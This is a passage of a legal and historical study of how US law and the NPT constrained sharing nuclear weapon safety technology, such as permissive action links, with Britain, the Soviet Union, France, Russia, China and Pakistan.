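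For weapon designs, the President considers the defence and security of the United States. Under the 1994 amendment, the President must instead find that the exchange promotes the security interests of "the United States and the nation concerned". Congress thus accepted that giving a country nuclear secrets could serve both countries' security even if they had no common defence, which is close to the main argument for sharing safety technology.

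The amendment that added section 144(d) also repealed a 1992 provision, which had let the President publish Restricted Data about the American stockpile if former Soviet states agreed to release theirs in return. Under section 144(d), the President could instead share data with one government without publishing it. The Congressional Research Service's 2005 account of the rules for releasing nuclear information does not mention section 144(d), so it makes the Act look more restrictive than it was.

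Whether the amendment covers a PAL depends on the meaning of "control", which is also hard to interpret in Article I. The amendment pairs "control" with "accounting" for both weapons and nuclear materials, and nuclear materials don't have arming codes. The pair therefore more naturally means knowing where every warhead is and keeping it from going missing. Data about how seals, tags or detectors respond to a warhead would fit that meaning. A PAL, as a lock in the firing circuit, could also be covered because it gives a government more control over its weapons, but that reading is strained.

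Insensitive explosive and environmental sensing devices fit even less well. Congress had explicitly named features like these in a 1992 law limiting American nuclear tests, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code. That law listed three "modern safety features": insensitive high explosive, fire-resistant cores and an enhanced system against accidental detonation. The amendment Congress passed two years later mentions none of them. The 1992 law also shows how closely such features are tied to weapon design, since it allowed up to fifteen tests over four years, mainly to make sure that warheads fitted with them were safe.

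### Working on another country's weapon

Besides protecting secrets, the Act makes it a crime under section 92 for any person to "knowingly participate in the development of" any atomic weapon, or to make, transfer or possess one, except as section 91 allows. The ban also applies to American nationals abroad, and it covers other countries' weapons, including China's. The Act's definition of a person includes government agencies other than the old Atomic Energy Commission, so the Defense Department could not simply send its own engineers to help.

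An engineer who helped design a lock into a new Chinese warhead could break this law without revealing any American secrets. It is less clear whether fitting an external lock to a finished warhead counts as taking part in its "development". The answer probably depends on how much the work changes the weapon, as it does for "manufacture" in Article I. Congress added the words about development and about conduct abroad only in December 2004, so they did not affect decisions about China in the 1990s or about Pakistan in 2001.

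### How the Act differs from Article I

The Act and the treaty often differ on the items compared earlier. Helping China fence a weapon store raises no problem under Article I and little under the Act, unless the Americans need to discuss warheads to plan the fence. Giving China a classified PAL design is lawful under Article I, but the Act forbids it because China is not a US ally. An unclassified seminar on PALs for Pakistani officers uses no Restricted Data, so the Act does not forbid it, but its legality is doubtful under a broad reading of Article I.

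Restricted Data includes "all data concerning" weapon design, which can cover a spoken answer at a seminar. If a Chinese scientist describes a weapon lock and asks whether it would work, an American who says yes based on classified knowledge may be disclosing Restricted Data.

Congress can amend the Act without any foreign government's agreement, as it did in 1958 and 1994, but it cannot amend Article I, which is a promise to the other parties to the treaty. Repealing every restriction in the Act would free the United States to share locks with China, but it would not settle whether the treaty allows sharing them with Pakistan.

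A new treaty could achieve the same result as an amendment. Under section 121 of the Act, any provision of the Act that conflicts with an international arrangement made after August 1954 has no force while the conflict lasts. A treaty requiring the United States and China to help protect each other's weapons would therefore override any conditions in the Act that conflicted with it. The next section weighs against helping Pakistan, because it instructs officials to "give maximum effect" to the policies in such arrangements, which include the NPT. American law, as well as the NPT itself, therefore gives officials applying the Act a reason to take Article I seriously.

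### Trade rules for states outside the NPT

The remaining rules concern goods and money more than secrets, and they depend heavily on *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check whether a country is using civilian nuclear material for weapons. Full-scope safeguards cover all of a country's nuclear material. India and Pakistan allowed safeguards at only some of their facilities, excluding those that supplied their weapons programmes.

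Congress tightened the Atomic Energy Act in 1978 to require a formal cooperation agreement for significant nuclear trade. To keep receiving American supplies, a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Congress also cut off nuclear exports to any such state that tested a nuclear device after 10 March 1978, a rule that applied to India and Pakistan when they tested in 1998. The President may waive the standard terms for a civilian agreement, but not for the military agreements that would cover the sharing of weapon data. In 2005 the Congressional Research Service knew of no case in which a President had waived the safeguards requirement. Congress allowed an exception for India in 2006, but only for civilian cooperation.

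The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an association of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports. Since 1992 its guidelines have required full-scope safeguards before a member supplies anything on its "trigger list". The list covers reactors, enrichment plants, nuclear material and other goods made specifically for nuclear use, along with the technology for them. The United States had already applied this policy for about a decade. In 2008 the group made an exception for India's civilian programme but not for Pakistan's.

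These guidelines have little direct bearing on a warhead lock, because the group exists to govern trade in material and equipment for making nuclear fuel and explosives. They matter more for the *dual-use* goods on a second list, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The US Commerce Department requires a licence to export those goods to countries outside the group, such as India and Pakistan in 2005.

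American export controls also depend on who will receive the goods. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules for commercial and dual-use exports, include an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive items subject to the rules without a licence. The number of Indian and Pakistani organisations on the list grew sharply after the 1998 nuclear tests. In 2005 it still included India's main weapons research centre and Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, and it also listed organisations in China, Russia and Israel.

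Under a 1990 policy, the Commerce Department can require a licence for goods that normally need none, even an ordinary security camera. The policy applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the goods in nuclear explosive work or at a nuclear site without safeguards, such as a Pakistani warhead store. Officials reviewing an application consider whether the country belongs to the NPT, has full-scope safeguards and has a cooperation agreement with the United States, none of which is true of Pakistan.

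A licence requirement is still much weaker than a ban. The Congressional Research Service thought the United States could provide cameras, seals, locks and barriers for protecting nuclear material under licence. It saw a larger obstacle in an unwritten American policy of supplying nothing to nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards. An administration could drop such a policy without asking Congress. The Service also expected that India and Pakistan would find it cheaper and politically easier to buy commercial security equipment and install it themselves.

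### Sanctions and their waivers

Congress passed several sanctions laws to discourage countries from building nuclear weapons. The Glenn and Symington amendments of 1977 cut off American aid to countries that imported the technology to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used fuel. The amendments could have stopped aid to Pakistan for years, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the Carter, Reagan and first Bush administrations waived them because Pakistan was supporting Afghan refugees and guerrillas.

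In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which applied only to Pakistan. Aid could continue only if the President determined that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one. In 1990, shortly after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush did not make that determination, and the aid ended. In 1995 Congress narrowed the amendment to cover only military aid.

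After India and Pakistan conducted nuclear tests in 1998, the law required President Clinton to impose another set of sanctions on both countries. For a time the Commerce Department refused licences for any export to either country that it controlled for nuclear or missile reasons. President George W. Bush lifted these restrictions in autumn 2001, after determining that they did not serve American national security, and the department went back to judging such exports case by case.

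Such sanctions could stop the United States from paying for a fence in Pakistan even where neither Article I nor the secrecy rules applied. None of them made an exception for equipment to protect warheads. But presidents repeatedly waived or lifted them when they needed Pakistan's help, against the Soviet Union in the 1980s and against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in 2001.

These sanctions also lose much of their original purpose once a country has tested a weapon. The Congressional Research Service asked whether lesser restraints were still useful after a country had crossed the most serious limit. Supporters of keeping them replied that relaxing the rules would set a bad precedent. That concern is about other countries that might test later, and it is no reason to think that withholding a fence from Pakistan makes Pakistan's own weapons less dangerous.

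### The 2002 statute

In 2002, Congress adopted a policy of helping India and Pakistan protect their nuclear devices, set out in section 1601 of Public Law 107-228, a law authorising the State Department's work. Congress wanted officials to encourage both countries, and "where appropriate" work with them, to have modern protective systems in place by 30 September 2003. It asked the President to report on progress by March 2003.

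The same section set the aim of persuading both countries to stop testing and to commit not to deploy nuclear weapons. Congress therefore wanted the weapons better protected but not deployed. A fence around a storage site serves both aims, but a PAL may work against the second. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text added that talks with India or Pakistan would not amount to recognising either as a nuclear-weapon state.

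The statute gave officials political support for offering help, but it removed none of the legal obstacles. All cooperation had to be consistent with American obligations under the NPT, and Congress did not explain what those obligations allowed, so officials could still conclude that Article I barred providing a PAL. The policy of encouraging protection also did not suspend the Atomic Energy Act's conditions for releasing Restricted Data.

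US law also restricted funding. Cooperative Threat Reduction, the programme that had helped secure the Soviet arsenal, could spend money only in the former Soviet Union until a defence law for the 2004 budget year allowed it to spend up to $50 million elsewhere. By January 2005 the administration had used $20 million of this, all of it to destroy chemical weapons in Albania. Under the original programme, the President also had to certify that a recipient was committed to goals such as respecting human rights and avoiding excessive military modernisation. It was unclear whether Congress would demand the same of India and Pakistan, which were both expanding their arsenals.

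Senator Richard Lugar, who had helped create the programme, introduced a bill in November 2004 to remove the certifications and the $50 million limit. It would also have let the administration spend the money "notwithstanding" other laws. The bill did not get out of committee. Such a clause can override other American statutes, including sanctions, but it cannot release the United States from its obligations to the other NPT parties.

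## How safety help was given within the law

Between the late 1950s and the early 2000s, the United States gave safety help to Britain, the Soviet Union, France and Russia. All of them count as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so Article I did not forbid assisting them, and the main legal obstacle was the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules. American officials found several ways to work within those rules, or at least to claim that they had. They shared weapon designs with Britain under a formal agreement, but with the others they mostly used channels that conveyed much less information.

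### A full agreement with Britain

In July 1958 Britain and the United States signed a mutual defence agreement, days after Congress had allowed the exchange of weapon designs with countries that had made substantial progress of their own. Britain easily met the conditions because it belonged to NATO and had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The agreement lets American scientists give British scientists Restricted Data on weapon design, and a 1959 amendment extended it to nonnuclear parts. The Los Angeles Times report *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* quotes the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman, who wrote in 1989 that the two countries exchanged weapon designs "routinely".

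Under an agreement like this, the two sides don't need a separate channel for safety technology, because an engineer explaining a permissive action link (PAL) or a fire-resistant core is also allowed to explain the warhead around it. The agreement permits sharing but does not require it, and neither side may hand over a complete weapon.

### Publishing the idea for the Soviet Union

The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to lock its weapons too. Moscow could never have qualified as a partner in mutual defence, so American officials made the idea public instead. Press articles described the new locks from 1961 onwards. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke about them at an arms control conference. American participants discussed the locks with Soviet scientists at a 1963 meeting of Pugwash,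 a conference series where researchers from both blocs discussed nuclear dangers.

The Soviet Union learned from this that a weapon could carry a coded switch and that the United States thought the switch worth having. It did not learn how the circuit worked, where the switch sat in the warhead or how well it resisted tampering. Under the Atomic Energy Act, officials could release those first two facts without an agreement with any foreign government.

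The NPT did not exist until 1968, so this case says nothing about how officials understood Article I.

It hardly mattered that publishing the bare idea of a lock made it available to every country. China, then preparing its first test, could read the same articles, but knowing that American bombs had locks would not have helped it build a bomb. The idea was also of limited use to the Soviet Union, whose engineers could learn that a lock was feasible but still had to design one. The Soviet Union did eventually fit locks to its weapons, though it is hard to tell how much the American publicity contributed.

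### France and the principles of the PAL

American governments opposed the French nuclear programme for most of the 1960s. President Nixon secretly reversed that policy after he met President Pompidou in February 1970, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified papers with commentary. In March 1971 he approved limited help with French missiles and separate talks on nuclear safety. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told him that these steps would be a "political gesture to Paris" and would not require a major change of policy towards other countries. The missile help caused much more argument inside the administration than the safety talks did.

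Before the safety talks could begin, officials had to win over Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They then told the American negotiators not to share Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. The ban on Formerly Restricted Data was awkward because that category included information on safety and storage, the subject of the talks. The negotiators could explain the principles of permissive action links (PALs) but not the details, although one document suggests there was a loophole for some of them.

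The talks started in June 1972. By then anyone could read about the principle of a PAL, so the French mainly gained the chance to ask questions. The Americans expected to learn more about the French arsenal.

### Negative guidance

A more controversial kind of help, *negative guidance*, was also based on answering questions. It means telling another state's scientists whether their own idea is on the right track without giving them a design. Ullman made the practice public in 1989, after interviewing more than 100 former officials. Tertrais notes in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French president from 1974 to 1981, also mentioned it in his 1991 memoirs.

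The declassified papers show that in the summer of 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for negative guidance on the trigger of a French warhead. Kissinger described the method to him: "we can critique what you are doing. We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'"

An invented example shows how this might work for a lock. A French engineer tells an American colleague that his team could check the code in the aircraft cockpit or inside the bomb. The American says he would not spend money on the cockpit version. Six months later the French engineer returns with a plan for a lock inside the bomb and asks whether it should allow unlimited attempts at the code. The American advises against that too. The French team has now dropped two bad designs without building them, although the American has not drawn a circuit, named a component or handed over a document.

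A series of answers like these can convey a lot of information. An account of the French case on History News Network compares the method to twenty questions. If every design on a list is equally likely to be the right one, a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the list. Ten answers can then identify one design among 1,024, and twenty can identify one among about a million. Real engineering choices are rarely this simple, and the French had to think of the right option before anyone could approve it. Still, a government that monitors only the documents it hands over could miss much of the information it shares.

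### Did negative guidance obey the Act?

Kissinger believed that negative guidance did not need congressional consent, apparently because it did not directly transfer information that the Act regulates. Galley readily agreed, saying that "choosing between two ways of triggering doesn't need Congressional approval."

Answering a French engineer's questions aloud could still violate the Atomic Energy Act, because a spoken answer can disclose Restricted Data. If an American says no because a secret test failed, the engineer learns something about the test's result.

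Kissinger's staff came to doubt the method. In 1975 his aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told French officials that the White House had not approved negative guidance on the trigger because it might violate the Act, and that it had promised only to "look at the problem". President Ford's directive of June 1975, which expanded the help with French missiles, also ruled out giving France Restricted Data. Giscard d'Estaing kept asking, and that August he told Ford and Kissinger that it would help if the Americans could tell his people more "negatively".

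The papers released so far do not show whether or when American officials approved negative guidance on the trigger. Ullman thought the cooperation was probably most intense later in the 1970s, under President Carter. His interviewees admitted that nobody could be sure what American scientists had told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner. If the scientists gave such advice on warhead design, they were evading the Act.

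Ullman wrote that the cooperation with France "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". The George H. W. Bush administration confirmed the cooperation but denied breaking the law. It cited a 1961 agreement that let the two countries exchange classified information on training, military planning, protection against the effects of nuclear weapons and the operation of delivery systems. Exchanges under the agreement stopped in 1966, when France left NATO's military command, and resumed in 1972. A 1985 amendment extended the agreement to the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities and installations. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that France also confirmed receiving technical help but insisted that its nuclear forces were independent.

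This is a good defence of much of the cooperation. Ullman himself conceded that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges mostly avoided weapon design. But the defence does not cover negative guidance on a warhead in the 1970s, because warhead design is not among the subjects the administration listed from the 1961 agreement, and the amendment came too late.

The French case is also a weaker precedent for safety help than it appears. Galley asked for hints about a warhead's trigger, while the talks on safety ran separately and had their own limits. The released papers don't show Americans using negative guidance to pass on a lock or another safety device. The 1985 amendment suggests that the two governments preferred a written agreement when they wanted to exchange classified safety information.

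Article I did not prohibit this help, but the Wilson Center's commentary argues that giving France design information would have raised questions about American good faith, because the United States had only just ratified the NPT. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency took the treaty seriously even where its text allowed them to act.

### Equipment that stayed outside the warhead

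After the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of its nuclear weapons had to be moved to storage sites and dismantling plants in Russia, some of them from other newly independent countries. The Cooperative Threat Reduction program, often called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who proposed it, let the United States help with transporting, storing and dismantling them.

*A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of Americans and Russians who took part in this work and in the laboratory exchange that followed. David Nokes worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers many of the nonnuclear parts of American weapons. He recalled that a Soviet delegation led by Viktor Mikhailov, who became Russia's minister of atomic energy, came to Washington in November 1991. Mikhailov was most interested in emergency equipment and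 plutonium containers.

Sandia set out to design a container that could carry or store a warhead's plutonium core and survive an accident. The container had to meet international criteria, and the designers put early versions through impact and fire tests. They also needed to know the size and heat output of the Russian cores, which Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project, called "delicate issues". Designing even a container can therefore require some knowledge of the weapon, though in this case the Russians had to decide what to reveal.

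The container, like the programme's blankets and railcars, did not change how a warhead worked, so American engineers did not have to disclose how to build a warhead. Congress had authorised the programme, and Russia was a nuclear-weapon state. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet weapons on their territory but joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. Helping to move those weapons to Russia could hardly count as helping the three countries acquire nuclear weapons.

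The Congressional Research Service reported that supporters of the programme cited the key principle that American help should improve physical protection without making the weapons more capable in war. The programme's storage and transport work covered weapons and material that were leaving service, so officials could avoid asking whether they were helping Russia's active force. According to Senator Lugar, the programme had separated 6,564 Russian warheads from their missiles by early 2005.

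The principle is hard to enforce because a railcar that takes an old warhead to a dismantling plant can also take a new one to a missile base, and money that Russia saved on railcars could go to other military projects. Some critics of Nunn-Lugar raised the objection about money at the time. Both worries were less pressing in Russia, because the weapons were leaving service, than they would be in a country that was enlarging its arsenal.

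### The exchange between weapon laboratories

In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a separate talk about taking warheads apart safely. Paul White, who represented Los Alamos in this work, saw an opportunity but thought that both governments had to be involved. Washington was slow to answer. In the meantime, Sandia used its own funds to set up a programme of joint seminars and small projects. The State Department approved the seminars, and by the end of September 1993 the laboratories had 40 projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 altogether.

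In December 1994, the governments of the United States and the Russian Federation (1994) signed an agreement on exchanging information about "nuclear warhead safety and security", which the participants called WSSX, for Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. It covered the safety of warheads during dismantling, the protection of warheads "through external means", and joint study of what was already public about warhead design, so that the two countries could recommend criteria for what to publish.

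Article 6 of the agreement allowed the exchange of unclassified information only, but the two sides could still mark information as "sensitive". The recipient then had to limit access to it and could not pass it to an uninvolved country without consent. This avoided the main drawback of publication, because the laboratories could share information with each other without releasing it to the world.

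Unclassified information could be very useful. At a workshop in the Russian weapons city of Sarov in June 2000, American specialists explained how they used a solvent to remove high explosive that had stuck to other warhead components. The Russians answered that the United States "has given us a gift". The help concerned the inside of a warhead, but one due to be destroyed. Because the topic was sensitive, the laboratories held only one workshop on dismantling warheads safely.

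### Did the exchange run without an agreement?

The Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement before the United States gives another country Restricted Data. The two governments had limited the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange to unclassified information, so they did not need one, and nobody had to waive the requirement. Some accounts say the exchange ran without the agreement that the Act normally requires, which is true only in this narrow sense.

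The American energy secretary and the Russian minister of atomic energy signed a different kind of formal agreement for the exchange. The agreement took effect in June 1995 and set up a steering committee with members from both countries' energy and defence ministries. Each side had to follow its own laws, so the agreement did not override the Act. Two months before the signing, Congress had created a way to share some Restricted Data with countries that were not allies, but the governments did not use it for this exchange.

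The claim fits the seminars of 1993 better. White said they went ahead "without a formal governmental agreement", though the Departments of State and Energy had given permission. Nokes said the laboratories chose safety and security as their subject partly because it let them do meaningful work while "avoiding classification concerns".

### A Russian system for watching Russian warheads

The exchange's most ambitious project concerned a system for monitoring a warhead inside its container. Russian weapons institutes and commercial companies designed a system called AMIS while Sandia was developing a comparable American system, the T-1. Sandia then tested AMIS, and VNIIA, a Russian institute that does work similar to Sandia's, tested the T-1. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA said the tests proved that both systems worked and did similar things.

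A follow-on project called TOBOS took the Russian system out of the laboratory. The Russian defence ministry's directorate for nuclear weapons offered test sites near St Petersburg, where specialists tried versions of AMIS for storage buildings, road vehicles and trains. American and Russian military agencies both took part, which was rare in the exchange. After TOBOS ended, the Russian defence ministry began using some of the technology at its facilities.

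TOBOS avoided most of the difficulties that a lock would have raised. Russia built the system itself, so it did not have to trust American hardware next to its warheads. The system monitored a warhead in its container but did not control whether the warhead could fire.

### The limits of the exchange

In March 1996 President Clinton approved a wider policy of scientific cooperation with Russia, partly to contribute to the "safe and secure maintenance and drawdown" of the Russian stockpile. Maintenance goes beyond dismantling because it concerns weapons Russia intended to keep. Article I would have made it hard to defend the same aim in a policy toward Pakistan.

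A protocol the two countries agreed in Moscow that June put the policy into practice. According to a presentation published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), scientists could work together only on unclassified topics and had to avoid direct applications to warheads. Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy minister of atomic energy, said the joint research gave neither side practical solutions for its warheads but deepened the basic science both relied on.

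Participants did not always keep the programmes separate. Rodion Voznyuk, a Russian weapons scientist, said participants "disguised" some laboratory projects as Nunn-Lugar projects because the laboratories' own programme had no money at the time. A project's legal description could therefore depend on which programme could pay for it.

None of these arrangements exempted the laboratories from export controls. After a meeting between the two countries' ministers, the Russians believed that the United States would supply them with modern high-speed computers, but the State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer. Energy Department officials tried unsuccessfully to reverse the decision, and Freedman said the matter remained a sore point for years.

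The two countries renewed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange in 2000, but by the 2003 budget year both the funding and the list of permitted topics were shrinking. Worries about liability made contracts harder to approve. The Russians also wanted a more formal agreement between the governments than the 1996 protocol. Joint work under the protocol eventually dwindled to annual meetings where scientists presented papers.

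## China's request in the 1990s

China repeatedly asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs) in the 1990s, but its first known request came in 1982. That year Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director who wanted every nuclear-armed country to have these locks, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked him to pass on a request for PAL technology. He did, and by his account Energy Department officials refused because the NPT did not allow such help. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026) retells the story from an interview Agnew gave. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what followed.

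If the officials gave that reason, they misread the treaty, because Article I does not forbid assisting a nuclear-weapon state. China had not yet joined the NPT, but it still counted as a nuclear-weapon state because the treaty defines that status by the date of a country's first test. This account relies on Agnew's memory, so the officials may have said something more careful.

They could have correctly cited the mutual-defence condition in the Atomic Energy Act as grounds for refusal. China came closer to meeting that condition in 1982 than it has since. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001), a Washington Post report, describes the two governments at that time sharing intelligence on the Soviet Union, running joint listening posts near its southern borders and smuggling arms to Afghan rebels. But this secret cooperation was not the formal arrangement that the Act requires.

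### Nine trips after Tiananmen

In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the student protests around Tiananmen Square. Chinese weapon scientists later told an American visitor, Danny Stillman, that splits in their military during the crisis had shown them the danger of someone using a nuclear weapon without authority.

Stillman was a weapon scientist and an intelligence analyst. In *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman* (2001), written for a lawsuit over his unpublished memoir, he states that he led the intelligence division at Los Alamos from July 1978 to January 1992. He made nine trips to China between the spring of 1990 and the summer of 1999, some with colleagues and some after he retired in late 1993. He got the Energy Department's permission before each trip, and an American intelligence officer questioned him afterward.

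The Chinese asked for PALs from the first visit. "Every trip, they asked for that," Stillman told Coll. They wanted older PAL technology, which they thought would make their own bombs safer without making American ones less secure. Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official under President Clinton, believed the Chinese were sincere and recalled "a big debate" in Washington over how far to go.

According to Coll, the United States eventually declined, and by the mid-1990s China had turned to Russia for PAL technology. He does not name the officials who refused or give their legal reasoning.

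China also talked to Stillman because it wanted to repair relations with the United States after Tiananmen and because its scientists liked to show off what they had built. Stillman acknowledged that some of them were also looking for secrets. But China's interest in locks was probably not a pretext invented after Tiananmen, since the 1982 request came years earlier.

### The 1994 visits

In February 1994 a group linked to the Chinese weapons programme toured the three American weapon laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It included General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in Chinese defence research, and Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The group also asked to see the Nevada test site because Americans had seen China's test site at Lop Nur, but the Energy Department did not approve the visit.

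Hecker went to China that March and then sent the Energy Department a paper on possible cooperation. From their conversations, he and his colleagues concluded that China had designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on strict procedures to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked insensitive high explosive and did not seem to be *one-point safe*, or protected against a nuclear yield if the explosive went off at a single point. If that was right, China needed safer warheads at least as much as it needed locks, and helping with warhead safety would have involved the Americans much more deeply in weapon design than helping with locks.

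In October Hecker returned with four colleagues and visited the academy's main site at Mianyang. His hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety before a test ban. They were particularly interested in working with the Americans on the safety and security built into weapons. Hecker recommended to the Energy Department that a joint programme include weapon safety, along with basic science, securing nuclear material and converting defence work to civilian use.

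That same week, China carried out a test at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge. He cites the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who wrote in a later history that the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, a step towards missiles carrying several warheads each. China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive high explosive in a July 1996 test. Because China was making its warheads both safer and more capable in the same test series, an American who helped with one aim would have found it hard to avoid helping with the other.

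### The reasons officials gave

Officials had at least three worries about helping China, none of which was the NPT. Sanger and Broad reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had not given China PAL technology because of the worry that sharing it would reveal too much about American weapons. The most specific fear is that China would learn how to defeat American locks, since knowing how a lock detects tampering makes it easier to open a stolen weapon that has one.

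China seems to have asked for older technology to meet this concern, since an early mechanical combination lock would reveal little about a modern device inside a warhead. But this did not fully resolve the concern, because the United States kept some locks in service for decades, and only American designers could judge what an old model revealed about a new one.

The other two worries applied to any cooperation with Chinese weapon scientists. Hecker writes that most of Washington was concerned about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The second concern is somewhat related to nonproliferation, since China might pass a design on to another country. China was still giving Pakistan nuclear assistance in the early 1990s. But the fear that China would pass technology on is different from a treaty ban on giving it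 to China.

### Which laws stood in the way

The Atomic Energy Act was the firmest legal obstacle. Since China was not a mutual-defence partner, the Act barred US officials from sharing either a classified PAL design or the lock itself. Even an old design was off limits unless officials declassified it, and they still could not have supplied the hardware.

The effect of the sanctions that Congress passed after Tiananmen is harder to assess. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, they suspended nuclear cooperation with China and added a condition to a civilian agreement the two governments had concluded in 1985. President Clinton waived the suspension in January 1998, and the agreement took effect that March. It covered peaceful uses such as power reactors, so the waiver did not make PALs available. The sanctions also did not prevent all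 contact between weapon laboratories, since American and Chinese scientists had been working together for more than two years before the waiver. The sanctions probably made help with weapons harder to defend in Congress, but the Act would have prevented the United States from sharing PALs even without them.

Neither law clearly prevented an unclassified talk about how PALs work, like the one the United States had given France in 1972. In July 1994 the United States set up a laboratory exchange with China that did not include warhead safety. In December it signed an agreement with Russia for unclassified exchanges on that subject.

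### What the laboratory exchange covered

The exchange with China began with a July 1994 letter from Robert Einhorn, a senior nonproliferation official at the State Department. He asked the Energy Department to start scientific contacts with China but suggested limiting them at first to arms control and nonproliferation. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's China projects, describes the exchange in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Officials from six parts of the American government oversaw it. Unlike the much larger Russian programme, it sent no money to China, and each side contributed its own equipment and work.

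The main project was a joint demonstration of ways to protect and account for nuclear material, held in 1998 at a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing. The two sides equipped a vault-type room containing real nuclear material. The Chinese provided the instruments that measure the material without opening its containers. The Americans supplied physical protection sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software.

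This work built on earlier training. After China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, the Energy Department began inviting Chinese specialists to American laboratories to learn how to measure and track nuclear material. Five had completed long stays by July 1994. Hecker credits these specialists with founding China's system for accounting for nuclear material, which they first applied to the country's two nuclear power plants.

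The exchange also covered export controls, monitoring of the test ban, and tracking of nuclear material in transit. In August 1997 American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how weapon laboratories help a government decide which nuclear goods to control. Eighteen people from the weapons academy travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. However, the institute that had run China's nuclear tests turned down a joint study of earthquake-like signals from mining, because it feared that the data might help outsiders work out how powerful past tests had been.

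Prindle's list of current and planned projects includes nothing on PALs, safer explosives or one-point safety. It also includes nothing on personnel reliability, the vetting of people who handle weapons, although such vetting needs no weapon data and would have directly addressed the Chinese worry about divided loyalties. China therefore received help keeping nuclear material from going missing, but no help preventing an officer with a complete weapon from using it.

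Hecker had hoped that successful work on material would build enough trust to move on to weapon safety. Instead, he writes, Los Alamos lost the ties it had built with Chinese weapon scientists because of the close supervision and the addition of civilian institutes.

### The Cox report and the end of the exchange

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to espionage at the weapon laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The committee concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

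The report caused a political controversy, which worsened when Los Alamos dismissed the scientist Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage in April 1999. It agreed that China had obtained classified weapon information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work, but thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also wanted the laboratory contacts assessed separately, and it noted their potential value for safety and for command and control. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper defending the exchange, maintains that the contacts were under elaborate controls from the start.

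The espionage finding supports the general fear that China would use whatever weapon information it could get. It does not show that the exchange leaked anything, because the informant came forward in 1995, before the joint projects had begun.

The exchange stopped in 1999, though Congress did not abolish it. American officials and legislators discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government then broke off all relations with the Energy Department's laboratories. The Cox report cannot explain the American refusal to share permissive action links (PALs), because China had turned to Russia several years before the report came out.

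Attempts to restart the exchange failed because of its reputation in Washington. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to General Qian proposing to resume cooperation. Qian wanted a letter stating that the past work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks told Hecker that he could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial".

The two countries later did more work with civilian institutions. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved physical protection at eleven facilities holding radioactive material. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought together experts from both countries near Beijing for unofficial talks.

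### Chinese use control today

It is still uncertain whether Chinese warheads carry coded locks. Coll reports that China sought PAL technology from Russia, but this does not prove that Russia supplied it or that China installed it. In a 1994 paper, Hecker suggested only that Russia "may" have helped. More recently, he reviewed Russian public sources and found extensive cooperation between the two countries' weapon institutes, continuing to the present, but little mention of safety or security.

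Hecker believes that American help improved the protection of nuclear material at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institutes passed on what they learned. Elsewhere in the account, he is less sure how much of it the weapons complex adopted, since the Americans lost direct contact in 1999. Both judgements concern the protection of nuclear material, not locks on warheads.

China's reliance on procedures was easier to defend when its arsenal was small. Hecker puts the arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads now, and the US government expects more than 1,000 by 2030. He also describes a shift towards a more varied missile force held at greater readiness. If this shift puts a larger number of complete weapons in the hands of military units, coded locks will matter more than they did in 1989.

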